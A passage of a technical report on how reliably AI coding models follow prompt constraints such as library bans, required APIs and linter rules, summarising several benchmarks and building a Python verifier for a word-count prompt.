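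One of the two tasks also required all code to be in a single file, which is incompatible with CSS Modules. Tang attributes only five failures to this conflict. But both rules applied to every run of that task, so its 81% failure rate may be due as much to the contradictory prompt as to the model's habits.

A smaller experiment tested eight counter-intuitive bans outside styling on Anthropic's Opus, with nine runs each. Opus followed seven of the bans in every run, including those on `pathlib`, the `logging` module and f-strings, Python's usual way of inserting values into text. In all nine runs, it failed to follow the eighth, which prohibited `urllib`, a standard package for working with web addresses, and required raw network sockets instead.

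In those runs, the model did use sockets for the connection, but it imported `urllib.parse` to split the web address into its parts. That module processes text without contacting a server, so the import arguably complies if the ban is about network access. Read literally, however, the ban covers the whole package. Tang acknowledges that the breadth of the ban may explain some of the failures. The rule would be clearer if it were worded as either "no part of `urllib`" or "no `urllib.request`", the module that makes the connection.

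The abstract gives failure rates of 10% to 100% for constraints that oppose a model's defaults. The high rates come from the two styling rules and the `urllib` ban, while most of the other bans in the second experiment caused no trouble. A rule isn't hard to follow just because it opposes a model's defaults. Tang suggests that the forbidden tool's importance to the way the model normally does the task may matter more.

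The wording of the constraints made no detectable difference to compliance. Average compliance was 97.0% when the rules were written as full sentences, 96.3% when the same rules were short phrases, and 97.2% when they were compact tags such as `[!Y]NO_TW`, which bans Tailwind, a styling library. The confidence interval for the difference between tags and full sentences excludes effects of more than about three percentage points. The tags saved money by shortening the prompts by 25% to 30%.

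The checker originally reported 73 failures, but 26 were false rejects. For example, it flagged banned words in comments and confused variable names with module names. A review covered the flagged failures but only 30 of the passes, so false accepts may remain.

### Is "use X" easier to follow than "do not use Y"?

Tang also suggests that positive constraints are easier to follow than bans, because a ban requires the model to suppress the code it would otherwise write. The study didn't test this, and its results offer little support for it. Seven of the eight bans in the smaller experiment were never violated, while the most troublesome rules in the main experiment explicitly required CSS Modules.

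Bans are common in practice. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts collected from software code, finds that roughly 31% contain at least one negative instruction.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether agents follow prohibitions less often than instructions. It compares several ways of writing policies for coding agents, including direct instructions and prohibitions. The agents followed prohibitions significantly less often in two of four combinations of agent and model, those with Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. In a third, Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time however the policy was written. Phrasing a policy as a prohibition therefore seems to reduce compliance for some models. Conditional phrasing also reduced compliance in all three combinations where style made a significant difference. With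 Claude Opus 5, for instance, compliance was 78.0% for direct instructions and 64.2% for conditional ones.

It is difficult to vary polarity alone, because turning a ban into a requirement usually changes what counts as compliance. Suppose a program reads files in ten places, and at each one the model has a 3% chance of using `open()` out of habit. The probability that it obeys "Do not call `open()`" throughout is

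$$
0.97^{10} \approx 0.74
$$

If the rule is "Use `pathlib`" and the check requires only one use, the same model will almost never fail. The difference comes from the check, which fails a ban after one violation but passes a requirement after one use. A fair comparison would word the same demand as a requirement and as a ban, such as "use `pathlib` for every file access" and "do not access any file without `pathlib`".

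There is some evidence that naming a forbidden item can make a model more likely to use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word, such as "Paris", in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The instruction had raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes. But the study tested only one small model on single-word prompts, which are very different from a function call in a long program.

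For now, it is probably safest to state the ban together with its replacement, as in "Read files with `pathlib`; do not call `open()`", which at least makes clear what the author wants. Tang proposes also giving the model explicit steps for the replacement, but hasn't tested this.

### Required APIs that the model has never seen

A prompt may also require an API that is newer than the model's training data. The model then has to rely on the prompt, even where it contradicts the training data. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 270 real changes to Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy, all released after December 2023. The changes include 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 functions with a changed name, parameter or return type, and 97 new functions.

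The 11 models came from four families: DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a short example that used the updated API. The prompt always described the change, and in some conditions it also included the full documentation.

The study's adoption rate is the share of responses that use the update at all, even incorrectly. Its executable rate is the share of those responses that run without error in the right version of the library. In the table, both rates are averages over the models and the three kinds of change.

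| What the model received | Adoption rate (%) | Executable rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6 | 42.6 |
| Description and documentation | 92.9 | 66.4 |
| The same, with prompts to reason first and check the code afterwards | 95.1 | 73.9 |

The executable rate excludes responses that ignored the update, so it overstates how reliable the models were. When the model had only the description, about 34% of all responses both adopted the update and ran; with documentation, about 58% did.

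Models had the most trouble with changed functions. Even with documentation, the adoption rate was 87.1% and the executable rate was 58.2%. Ashik and colleagues suggest this is because most of the call looks familiar. A model that has seen a function thousands of times may write it the old way and miss the one parameter that changed.

Even with documentation, reasoning and self-checking, 195 responses didn't adopt the update. Of these, 82 (42.1%) completely ignored the supplied specification, 16.4% used only the old API, and 12.3% mixed the old and new APIs.

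These counts are approximate because GPT-5 mini judged whether each response had adopted the update, and it agreed with human reviewers 91.4% of the time. Its 8.6% disagreement rate is higher than the 6.6% of responses it classed as non-adopting. The models are also old, because Ashik and colleagues needed models whose training ended before the changes.

### Ignoring an API, inventing one and misusing one

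These failures have different symptoms. In one test, the prompt required `numpy.unique_values`, a function added in 2024 that returns the distinct values in an array. GPT-4o mini had the documentation but wrote this:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The generated program used the new function's name for a variable but called the older function. It runs and finds the distinct values, so only a check for the required call would catch the violation.

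An invented API usually causes an error as soon as Python tries to import or call it. Invented APIs were the main problem with newly added functions, where 63% of the responses that didn't adopt the new function contained a plausible function that doesn't exist. Constrained decoding can block such names.

A model can also choose the right function and use it incorrectly. When asked to use SciPy's `cubature`, which computes integrals, GPT-4o mini passed `rule='genz-malek'`, which the function doesn't accept. A search for the required call would pass this program, even though it crashes. In the condition with documentation, reasoning and self-checking, 781 responses adopted the update but didn't run. Nearly half of these failures were unrelated to the update, while wrong parameters caused 26.6% and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16%.

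In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) describe another possible failure, intent misuse, in which the code calls a real function with valid syntax but the function does the wrong job. They found that intent misuse and made-up APIs were particular problems in code from StarCoder-7B and a 2024 version of GitHub Copilot. Intent misuse is the hardest of these failures to detect automatically, because the name exists and the call may run. Replacing `matrix_rank` with `matrix_power`, as in the earlier decoding example, is an error of this kind.

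### Version numbers, documentation and validation

Developers often name a library version, hoping the model will write code for it. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They compared stable APIs, which stayed the same in all the versions covered, with evolving ones, which a library had added, removed or changed.

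In one task, models had to fill in a missing call in real code. Describing the function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the exact library version to the description changed the models' answers but did not make them more accurate, apparently because the models lack reliable knowledge of what each version contains.

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models scored higher overall, but their accuracy on evolving APIs fell just as steeply from older to newer versions. The main tests did not allow extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tests with it, scores rose but the gap remained.

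The models rarely called functions from the wrong version. When they chose the wrong function, it was usually a different one from the requested version or one that had never existed. Cipollone and colleagues think that models fall back on common functions that work in most versions, which hides how poorly they distinguish between versions. Version confusion was more visible in the parameters. When models had to recall a function's whole signature, generally 6% to 14% of their answers at the parameter level belonged to a different version.

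Knowing which library to use doesn't ensure that a model can import it correctly. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 Python files from models including Mistral and DeepSeek. The tasks involved LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, fast-changing frameworks for building applications on top of language models. They found at least one library error in 84 of the files, and 228 errors in total:

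| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong import path for something that exists | 93 |
| Missing import | 79 |
| Invented library, module or class | 28 |
| Outdated import | 17 |
| Import that the code never uses | 11 |

In a typical case, the model chose the right framework and class but used an outdated import path, importing `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models` instead of `langchain_openai`. The high error rate partly reflects the choice of frameworks, and more stable libraries would probably cause fewer errors.

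Majdoub and colleagues then built a system to reduce such errors. It identifies the libraries a task needs, retrieves their current documentation, generates the code and compiles it. A validator compares the imports and calls with the documentation and sends any errors back for correction. On 300 new tasks, the system reduced library errors for all five models tested. GPT-5's total fell from 168 to 104 and Llama 3's from 339 to 176.

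The researchers also removed one component at a time, using DeepSeek-V3. The model made 196 library errors with an ordinary prompt and 114 with the full system. Removing only document retrieval raised the total to 177, eliminating most of the improvement even though the validator and compiler were still running. The total was 149 without the validator and 132 without the compilation step. Current documentation therefore mattered most, which agrees with the results for changed APIs.

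The paper also reports that the share of correct programs rose from 81% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3. "Correct" here means only that the code compiled and met the library requirements, as the researchers didn't test its behaviour.

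## Several requirements at once: compliance measured apart from correctness

Prompts rarely contain just one requirement. Besides the counting rule, the `count_words` prompt has five: return only code, use the tags, keep the signature, use `Counter` and don't call `open()`. A program that meets the first four but calls `open()` could score 80% for meeting four of the five, or zero because the maintainer can't accept it as it is. Benchmarks use both kinds of score, and the same model can look reliable on one and poor on the other.

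### Scoring each instruction or the whole task

For a task with *k* instructions, let *I<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if the response meets instruction *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Instruction-level compliance is the share of instructions that the response meets. Task-level compliance is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise:

$$
C_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_j
\qquad\qquad
C_{\text{task}} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} I_j
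$$

Benchmarks then average each score over all tasks. Suppose a model follows each of five rules 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will follow all five in 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of tasks. With ten such rules, it will follow all of them in about 20% of tasks.

Real failures aren't independent, so this is only an approximation. An 85% average over five rules means an average of 0.75 broken rules per task. If the model breaks either all five rules or none, it fails 15% of tasks and complies fully in the other 85%. If it never breaks more than one rule per task, it fails 75% of tasks and complies fully in only 25%. An instruction-level score of 85% is therefore compatible with any task-level score from 25% to 85%.

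Treating instructions as independent sometimes gives a very close estimate of the task-level score. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude 4 Opus followed 85.6% of individual instructions when it had five at once. Independence predicts a task-level score of 46.0%, and the actual score was 46.75%. The approximation works badly for MultiCodeIF, the benchmark in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*. On tasks with four constraints about data structures, GPT-4o met 42.4% of individual constraints and met all four in 18.8% of tasks, while independence predicts 3%. Such constraints often depend on one another. For example, a program that doesn't use the required stack will also fail a requirement to call the stack's `pop()` operation.

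### SWE-IF: up to five linter rules per task

SWE-IF, which Zhong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures compliance and correctness on the same programs. It uses 30 instructions, drawn from the 800 or so rules of Ruff, a Python linter, and supplemented with some about text outside the code. Nine instructions cover coding style, nine cover logic (such as a maximum number of branches per function), six cover documentation, four cover error handling and two cover libraries. Ruff checks 27 of them.

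They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to filter the candidates by difficulty, removing any instruction that the model followed more than 90% of the time without a drop in its pass rate. The compliance scores therefore describe rules that are hard for models to follow, and would probably be higher for a random selection of linter rules. The filter also affects the correctness results, because an easy rule could normally stay only if it lowered the pass rate.

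The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. BigCodeBench provides 1,140 practical programming tasks, and LiveCodeBench provides 1,055 contest problems. For each task, Claude 4 Opus went through the 30 instructions in random order and picked five that were relevant and didn't conflict. Two of the researchers reviewed the choices for 100 tasks and found no mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues tested 31 models on the practical tasks and report contest results for 24, because the others too often failed to return a complete response. Each model received one to five instructions in two ways. In one, a single prompt contained the task and all the instructions. In the other, the model solved the plain task and then revised its code as each instruction arrived. The table shows task-level compliance with five instructions for some of the stronger models.

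| Model | Practical tasks, one prompt (%) | Practical tasks, successive edits (%) | Contest problems, one prompt (%) | Contest problems, successive edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 46.75 | 42.11 | 35.17 | 43.70 |
| GPT-5 | 34.39 | 48.51 | 40.95 | 50.14 |
| o4-mini | 41.32 | 41.84 | 27.20 | 32.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.70 | 33.68 | 29.57 | 32.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 30.18 | 44.04 | 11.94 | 27.87 |

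With a single prompt, the best scores of any model were 46.75% on practical tasks and 40.95% on contest problems. Successive edits usually improved compliance, and they raised the best scores to 48.51% and 50.14%, respectively.

Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. On practical tasks with five instructions in one prompt, seven leading models followed the library rules at least 97% of the time and the error-handling rules at least 96%, but the documentation rules only 52% to 81%. Using a named library seems much easier than formatting every docstring to a convention, unless the library rule conflicts with a model's habits (see "Required and forbidden libraries, methods and algorithms").

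An instruction's position had a smaller effect. When all the instructions came in a single prompt, models tended to follow the first one best. On practical tasks, for instance, Claude 4 Opus followed the first of five instructions 87.5% of the time, the fourth 84.0% and the fifth 86.2%. When the instructions came as successive edits, models followed the last one best. DeepSeek V3 followed the first in 61.7% of tasks and the last in 75.6%, perhaps because later revisions undid some of its earlier work. Compliance dipped clearly for the middle instructions only on the practical tasks.

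### How much correctness the instructions cost

Functional regression is the share of a model's original pass rate that it loses when the prompt adds instructions. If *S*<sub>0</sub> is pass@1 on the plain task and *S<sub>k</sub>* is pass@1 with *k* instructions, then

$$
FR_k = \frac{S_0 - S_k}{S_0}
$$

On the practical tasks, o4-mini's pass rate fell from 52.3% to about 47.3% when one prompt contained five instructions. This drop of five percentage points is a functional regression of 9.6% relative to the original pass rate.

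With five instructions in one prompt, the average regression was about 5.8% on practical tasks and 6.6% on contest problems. Most models began with a pass rate near 50% on the practical tasks, so their average loss there was a little under three percentage points. The average regression was larger for successive edits, at 9.3% on the same tasks.

The introduction to the SWE-IF paper states that pass@1 fell for all models, but the detailed results contain exceptions. With five instructions in one prompt, Claude 4 Opus improved by 2.1% on practical tasks and GPT-4o mini by 12.8% on contest problems, while Claude 3 Haiku lost 30.1% on contest problems. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the average loss, because the standard deviations were mostly below 0.35 percentage points when Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times each.

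Successive edits sometimes do better than a single prompt on both correctness and compliance. On contest problems, Claude 4 Opus lost 9.0% of its pass rate with one prompt and only 2.3% with edits, and its compliance was also higher with edits. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern. To choose between the two approaches, a developer would have to try both on the model they plan to use.

### Do people prefer models that comply?

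Zhong and colleagues compared their scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings covered 30 of the models and drew on over 800,000 votes about coding. The researchers combined compliance *C* (with one instruction) and correctness *S*<sub>0</sub> into a single score and varied the weight α between 0 and 1:

$$
\alpha C + (1 - \alpha) S_0
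$$

On practical tasks, the score matched the ratings best with a weight on compliance of 0.4 under Pearson correlation (which compares values) and 0.7 under Spearman correlation (which compares rankings). Compliance alone predicted the ranking better than correctness did on practical tasks, but worse on contest problems.

Zhong and colleagues found that the best mixture did clearly better than either part alone. Because weights of 0 and 1 were among the options, it was certain to do at least as well as the better part, but not to beat it. However, the voters hadn't asked for these linter rules, so the correlation can't show that compliance caused their preferences. Models that follow instructions well may also be better in other ways that people notice.

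### Other ways to build and check constraints

Four other benchmarks differ in who wrote the constraints and how they check whether a response meets them. Only some of them check signatures or required APIs, and two use an LLM judge for some or all of their checks.

| Benchmark | Source of constraints | Check for compliance | Check for correctness | Signatures | Required APIs and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
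| IFEvalCode | Human annotators | A separate program for each question | Tests | Given in the prompt | Includes algorithms |
| CIFE | The original prompts and GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Function names, where the prompt requires them | Includes libraries |
| MultiCodeIF | GPT-4-Turbo, using 27 constraint types | Programs for 16 types, GPT-4-Turbo as judge for 11 | None | Checked by program | Programs check libraries and method calls; the judge checks algorithms |
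| PACIFIC | A pool of small operations | Comparison with the output of reference code | The same comparison | None | None |

The gap that IFEvalCode found between correct and compliant code depends heavily on the programming language. No model in Yang and colleagues' results complied on more than 6.8% of the C# questions, while the best models complied on 53% of the shell script questions. Very large models scored about as low on C# as tiny ones, so the C# questions or their checks may be unusually strict.

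Two separate rates also don't show how many programs were both correct and compliant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct on 38.5% of the English questions and compliant on 22.6%, so the share that was both could be anything from zero to 22.6%. Gunnu and colleagues report this joint figure directly for CIFE, whose tasks have about seven constraints each:

| Model | Individual constraints met (%) | All constraints met (%) | All met and code correct (%) |
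|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 84.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 65.6 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1 | 17.7 | 5.5 |

The drop from the first column to the last is CIFE's main result. The abstract gives a range of 39% to 66% for meeting all constraints, but in the full results the 14 models range from 17.7% to 84.0%. Gunnu and colleagues report that their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed well with people on whether code met the constraints, but they give no such comparison for correctness.

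MultiCodeIF has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, met 63.0% of constraints when each task had only one. The six models averaged 73.6% on constraints about languages, libraries and method calls, but only 46.8% on interface constraints, such as parameter types and return values. In MultiCodeIF, the model has to write a signature from a description, whereas the agents in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR only had to leave an existing one alone. The benchmark doesn't test correctness, so it can't show whether a program with the wrong interface otherwise worked.

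Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied more often when it was told which constraint it had broken and asked to try again. Its compliance rose from 63.0% to 71.2% after one round of feedback and to 83.4% after four. Developers can give the same feedback whenever a program or judge can identify the broken requirement.

*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) measures something other than code writing. The model receives a chain of short functions, applies each one to the previous result without running any code, and reports the outputs. One function finds the next perfect square, and another shifts every letter back by one. Reference code produces the right answers, so the benchmark needs no judge, and a new random seed generates new questions.

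Six models each answered 15 sets of 99 questions, with between 3 and 15 functions per chain. On the hardest set, one model got 28% of the chains entirely right and almost all the others got none. Dreyfuss and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of combining instructions. They cite Claude 4 Sonnet, which got over 65% of individual functions right but scored zero on the hardest set. However, 0.65¹⁵ is about 0.2%, so we would expect a score of zero out of 99 even if combining the functions added no difficulty.

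### Longer conversations

SWE-IF's successive edits add at most five instructions to a short program. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer exchanges in September 2026. Each of its 100 software projects is built over about seven turns of conversation, with an average of 13 constraints per turn. The constraints cover the code, the agent's messages and the way it works, such as which tools it uses and in what order. Scripts check the simpler constraints, and a second coding agent judges the rest. Both the scripts' and the agent's verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

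The best of the 11 models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints but met every constraint in only 12.7% of turns. Claude Opus 4.6 met 78.6% of the constraints and met every constraint in 8.7% of turns. Full compliance became rarer as conversations continued. For GLM-5.2, it fell from 27.6% in the first two turns to 2.6% in turns nine and ten, and most models never achieved it after the sixth turn. Only the longer projects have nine or ten turns, so differences between projects may account for part of the decline.

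Models had more trouble when a user changed an existing constraint than when the user added a new one. If a user first requires `Counter` and later asks for a plain dictionary instead, both instructions remain in the conversation, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the old one interferes. Models also did badly on exact quantities, project-wide naming rules and the order of steps, but they nearly always used the right file paths and text encodings.

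The finished projects scored higher on required functions than on the constraints. Claude Opus 4.6's projects had 90.2% of the required functions, and 37.0% of its projects had all of them. Checklist length doesn't explain the higher scores, because the functional checklists averaged 16 items, slightly more than the lists of constraints for a single turn. But a different model judged the functions, and it agreed with people less often (85.5%).

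The software that runs the agent also affected compliance. GLM-5.2's rate of full compliance was 12.7% in Claude Code and 6.7% in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents. A compliance score therefore measures the model and its software together.

### Constraints with an order or a priority

Some requirements make sense only in relation to others. ANCHOR, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026, links individual constraints through three kinds of relation:

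- **AND** passes if the agent meets both constraints, such as adding a test and leaving the public functions unchanged.
- **THEN** also requires the right order. An agent that must reproduce a bug before fixing it fails if it does so only afterwards.
- **PRIORITY** links two constraints that conflict and specifies which matters more. It passes if the agent meets the more important one, whatever happens to the other.

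Checking THEN requires a record of the agent's actions, because the final code may be identical whichever order the steps were done in. ANCHOR therefore checks both the agent's actions and its code changes, using rules and an LLM judge.

Claude Opus 4.8 met 70.1% of individual constraints and satisfied 63.7% of the relations. The 63.7% average doesn't show how well it handled priorities, because the three relations require such different things. Across all the systems, failures were most common in the order of work, the use of tools and reporting.

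Some tasks may also be impossible to complete with full compliance. Five engineers reviewed the constraints in 50 tasks and judged 94% of the constraints feasible. Tasks have about eight constraints each, so if the infeasible ones were scattered at random, about 40% of tasks would contain at least one. Zhu and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that an agent can satisfy all of a task's constraints at once. The 19.0% rate of full compliance may therefore partly reflect flaws in the tasks.

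### Why correctness falls

Pass rates in SWE-IF may be lower because the instructions make the programming problem harder. One instruction allows only two branches per function by default, so a contest solution with six cases must be split into several functions, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. A human programmer would have the same difficulty.

Another possibility is divided effort, where the model solves the problem less well because it is also following the rules. In that case, even a rule about docstrings should lower the pass rate, and models should do better if they solve the problem before seeing any rules. The Claude 4 results on contest problems fit this, but on average, adding rules through successive edits lowered correctness more than giving them in a single prompt. That doesn't disprove divided effort, because each edit can also break working code.

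The rules may also exclude the solution that the model writes best. A model that has seen a problem solved recursively thousands of times may make mistakes when it has to use a loop. Rules would cause such mistakes mainly when they conflict with the approach the model uses by default, and a rule that requires that approach should cause none.

SWE-IF compares the same tasks with and without instructions, which measures the total effect of adding them. It can't separate these explanations, because the number of rules, prompt length and code difficulty all increase together. Adding five rules that the model's usual solution already satisfies could test for divided effort. If the pass rate still fell, neither harder code nor an excluded solution could explain it. A control prompt of the same length but without rules, like the one Fan used for JSON, would show how much of the effect comes from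 length alone.

It also remains unknown how much full compliance would reduce correctness. Even the best models broke at least one of five rules in about half of SWE-IF's tasks, and their pass rates include those programs. In ANCHOR, adding constraints raised the share of tasks that agents completed by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across 14 systems. As Zhu and colleagues point out, an agent can complete a task while ignoring a constraint, so this small change doesn't show that the constraints were harmless.

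Some of the measured loss may come from the tests rather than from incorrect code. Certain tests in BigCodeBench replace Python's `open()` with a stand-in to avoid needing a real file. A program that follows the instruction to use `pathlib` can bypass the stand-in and fail because the file doesn't exist, even though it would work with a real one. Zhong and colleagues warn about this in their appendix and advise against using the `pathlib` instruction for code that calls `open()`. This problem can explain only a small part of the average loss, since library rules made up just 2.2% of the instructions on practical tasks and 0.1% on contest problems.

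## Checking code against the specification by program

A compliance score is only as good as the check behind it, as the many false rejects in Tang's study of counter-intuitive rules showed. Checks differ in how much of a program they examine:

| Check | What it examines | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Characters | The tags are exact; a given string is absent | The difference between code and a comment |
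| AST search | The parsed program | The code contains a certain call, import or definition | What a name refers to when the code runs |
| Linter or type checker | The parsed program, plus rules about names and types | The code keeps a known rule; the return value fits its annotation | Any rule that nobody has written |
| Import and signature inspection | The loaded function | The name exists and Python accepts the specified call | Everything in the function's body |
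| Traced execution | One run, call by call | Which functions ran, and from where | Branches that this run didn't take |
| Tests | Results | The code is right on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and the means |
| Formal proof | All possible runs | A stated property holds for every input | Anything the formal statement leaves out |

The best check depends on the requirement, so those lower in the table are not always better. Tests cannot show whether `count_words` uses `Counter`, and a text pattern is enough to check the tags. Zhong and colleagues used existing linter rules where they fitted, and wrote their own AST searches and text patterns only for the rest. A formal proof is the strongest evidence about behaviour, but someone must first define mathematically what counts as a word, and the proof is only as good as that definition.

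Even a simple check can depend on a detail of the language. Python's `inspect.signature` reads the parameters of a loaded function. If the file begins with `from __future__ import annotations`, Python stores each annotation as text, so the check gets the string `'str'` instead of the type `str`. Hastings (2021) explains in *Add inspect.get_annotations()* that `inspect.signature` leaves such strings unevaluated by default. A verifier that compares them with real types will reject a correct signature unless it passes `eval_str=True`.

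### A verifier for the word-count prompt

The `count_words` prompt needs checks for the tags, the signature, the call to `Counter` and the ban on `open()`. The tags come first, because the other checks need the code between them:

```python
import ast

def extract(response):
    text = response.strip()
    if text.startswith("<solution>") and text.endswith("</solution>"):
        return text[len("<solution>"):-len("</solution>")]
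    return None
```

This check rejects any response with a friendly sentence before the opening tag, which a lenient extractor would accept. It allows blank lines outside the tags, since the prompt gives no reason to forbid them. Markdown fences inside the tags pass this check but cause a syntax error when Python parses the text in the next step.

The second function looks for one top-level definition of `count_words` and compares its parameters and return type with the prompt. `ast.unparse` turns a piece of the tree back into text with standard spacing, so `path:str` and `path: str` count as the same:

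```python
def signature_ok(tree):
    found = [n for n in tree.body
             if isinstance(n, ast.FunctionDef) and n.name == "count_words"]
    return (len(found) == 1
            and ast.unparse(found[0].args) == "path: str"
            and found[0].returns is not None
            and ast.unparse(found[0].returns) == "dict[str, int]")
```

For the last two requirements, the verifier collects the name of everything the program calls:

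```python
def called(tree):
    return {ast.unparse(n.func) for n in ast.walk(tree)
            if isinstance(n, ast.Call)}

def check(response):
    code = extract(response)
    if code is None:
        return {"tags": False}
    tree = ast.parse(code)      # a SyntaxError here also means failure
    names = called(tree)
    return {"tags": True,
            "signature": signature_ok(tree),
            "uses Counter": "Counter" in names,
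            "avoids open": "open" not in names}
```

The function reports each requirement separately, so a wrong signature doesn't hide a banned call. It correctly classifies all four programs at the start of the report as compliant or non-compliant. One of the compliant programs counts characters instead of words, a mistake that only a test would catch. The function searches the syntax tree rather than the text, so a comment about `open()` doesn't trigger the ban.

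### Hard cases

Those four programs are easy. The ones below are harder, and each is compliant apart from the feature shown.

| Program | Verdict of `check` | Right verdict | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `from collections import Counter as C`, then `C(words)` | Fail | Pass | False reject |
| `f = open`, then `f(path)` | Pass | Fail | False accept |
| A helper function calls `Counter`, and `count_words` uses the helper | Pass | Pass | None |
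| A helper function calls `Counter`, but nothing calls the helper | Pass | Fail | False accept |
| `Counter(words)` on a line of its own, then a counting loop | Pass | Fail | False accept |
| `if len(words) < 0: return dict(Counter(words))`, then a counting loop | Pass | Fail | False accept |
| `fileinput.input(path)`, a library function that calls `open()` itself | Pass | Depends on the ban | False accept if the ban covers libraries |

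The aliased import is the easiest to repair. The verifier reads the import statements, builds a table from each local name to its full name, and translates every call before comparing it:

```python
def imported(tree):
    table = {}
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for a in node.names:
                table[a.asname or a.name] = a.name
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
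            for a in node.names:
                table[a.asname or a.name] = f"{node.module}.{a.name}"
    return table

def full_name(node, table):
    head, dot, rest = ast.unparse(node).partition(".")
    return table.get(head, head) + dot + rest
```

`C(words)` now resolves to `collections.Counter`, and so does `collections.Counter(words)` after a plain `import collections`, which the first version also rejected. The table prevents a false accept as well, because a class called `Counter` that the program defines itself no longer matches.

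To catch assignments like `f = open`, the verifier should look for any mention of `open`, not just calls to it. It should also look for `io.open` and `builtins.open`, which are the same function. This is stricter than the prompt, because a program might use `open` as an ordinary variable name, but few compliant programs would do that.

A verifier that searched only the body of `count_words` would reject the program with a working helper. Searching the whole file avoids that mistake, but it also accepts a helper that nothing calls. A more careful verifier would start at `count_words` and follow its calls to other functions in the file.

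That still leaves the discarded result and the branch that never runs. In both, the call is present and correctly named, but it contributes nothing to the answer. One repair is to run the program with a doctored `Counter` and look for traces of it in the output:

```python
import collections

MARK = "two words"      # a single word can't contain a space

class Marked(collections.Counter):
    def __init__(self, *args, **kwargs):
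        super().__init__(*args, **kwargs)
        self[MARK] = 1

def counter_reaches_output(code, path):
    original, collections.Counter = collections.Counter, Marked
    try:
        space = {}
        exec(code, space)
        return MARK in space["count_words"](path)
    finally:
        collections.Counter = original
```

Every `Counter` that the program creates now contains one impossible word. If the word turns up in the returned dictionary, the `Counter` supplied at least part of the result. If the program threw its `Counter` away or never created one, the word is missing. This also settles the unused helper. (The function runs generated code, so it belongs in a sandbox.)

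The repair introduces a new false reject. A program might build a `Counter` and then copy out only the words it found in the file, with `{w: counts[w] for w in set(words)}`. This drops the impossible word, so the check rejects the program even though every count came from the `Counter`. A second run, with a stand-in that adds 1,000 to each count, would show that the program uses the `Counter`.

Running the program is a less reliable way to check for a banned call than for a required one. If a call to `open()` sits in a branch that the test file doesn't trigger, the trace won't show it. The AST search will find it, and a maintainer would probably want the call removed even if it can never run. So the verifier should run the program to check for the required call and search the AST for the banned one.

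The last case needs both. Like `read_text()`, `fileinput.input(path)` calls `open()` inside the standard library, where a search of the submitted code can't find it. Since version 3.8, Python can report such calls at run time through "audit hooks", functions it calls whenever the program does something notable, such as opening a file, importing a module or compiling code. Dower (2018) proposed them in *PEP 578*.

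A hook that fails the program whenever a file opens would reject the compliant version with `pathlib`, so it has to record where each call came from:

```python
import sys

openers = []

def hook(event, args):
    if event == "open" and args[0] == TEST_FILE:
        openers.append(sys._getframe(1).f_code.co_filename)

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

After the run, `openers` lists the source files whose code opened the test file. If the ban covers only the submitted program, the verifier fails the program when it appears in the list. If the maintainer wants all file access to go through `pathlib`, any other entry is a violation, including `fileinput`. The prompt has to state which rule applies, because the verifier can't determine that.

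Audit hooks added with `sys.addaudithook` are suitable for catching honest mistakes, but Python's documentation has warned since 2022 that malicious code can easily disable or bypass them (*Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*).

### Why no verifier is always right

No amount of repair will produce a verifier that is right about every program. Suppose somebody wrote a function `will_call_open(source)` that always correctly predicted whether a program would call `open()`. Take any program P that only calculates and never opens a file, and add one line at the end:

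```text
run P
open("notes.txt")
```

The new program calls `open()` exactly when P finishes, so the predictor would determine, for every such P, whether it finishes or runs forever. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in general. So `will_call_open` can't exist, and the same argument works for `Counter` or any other function.

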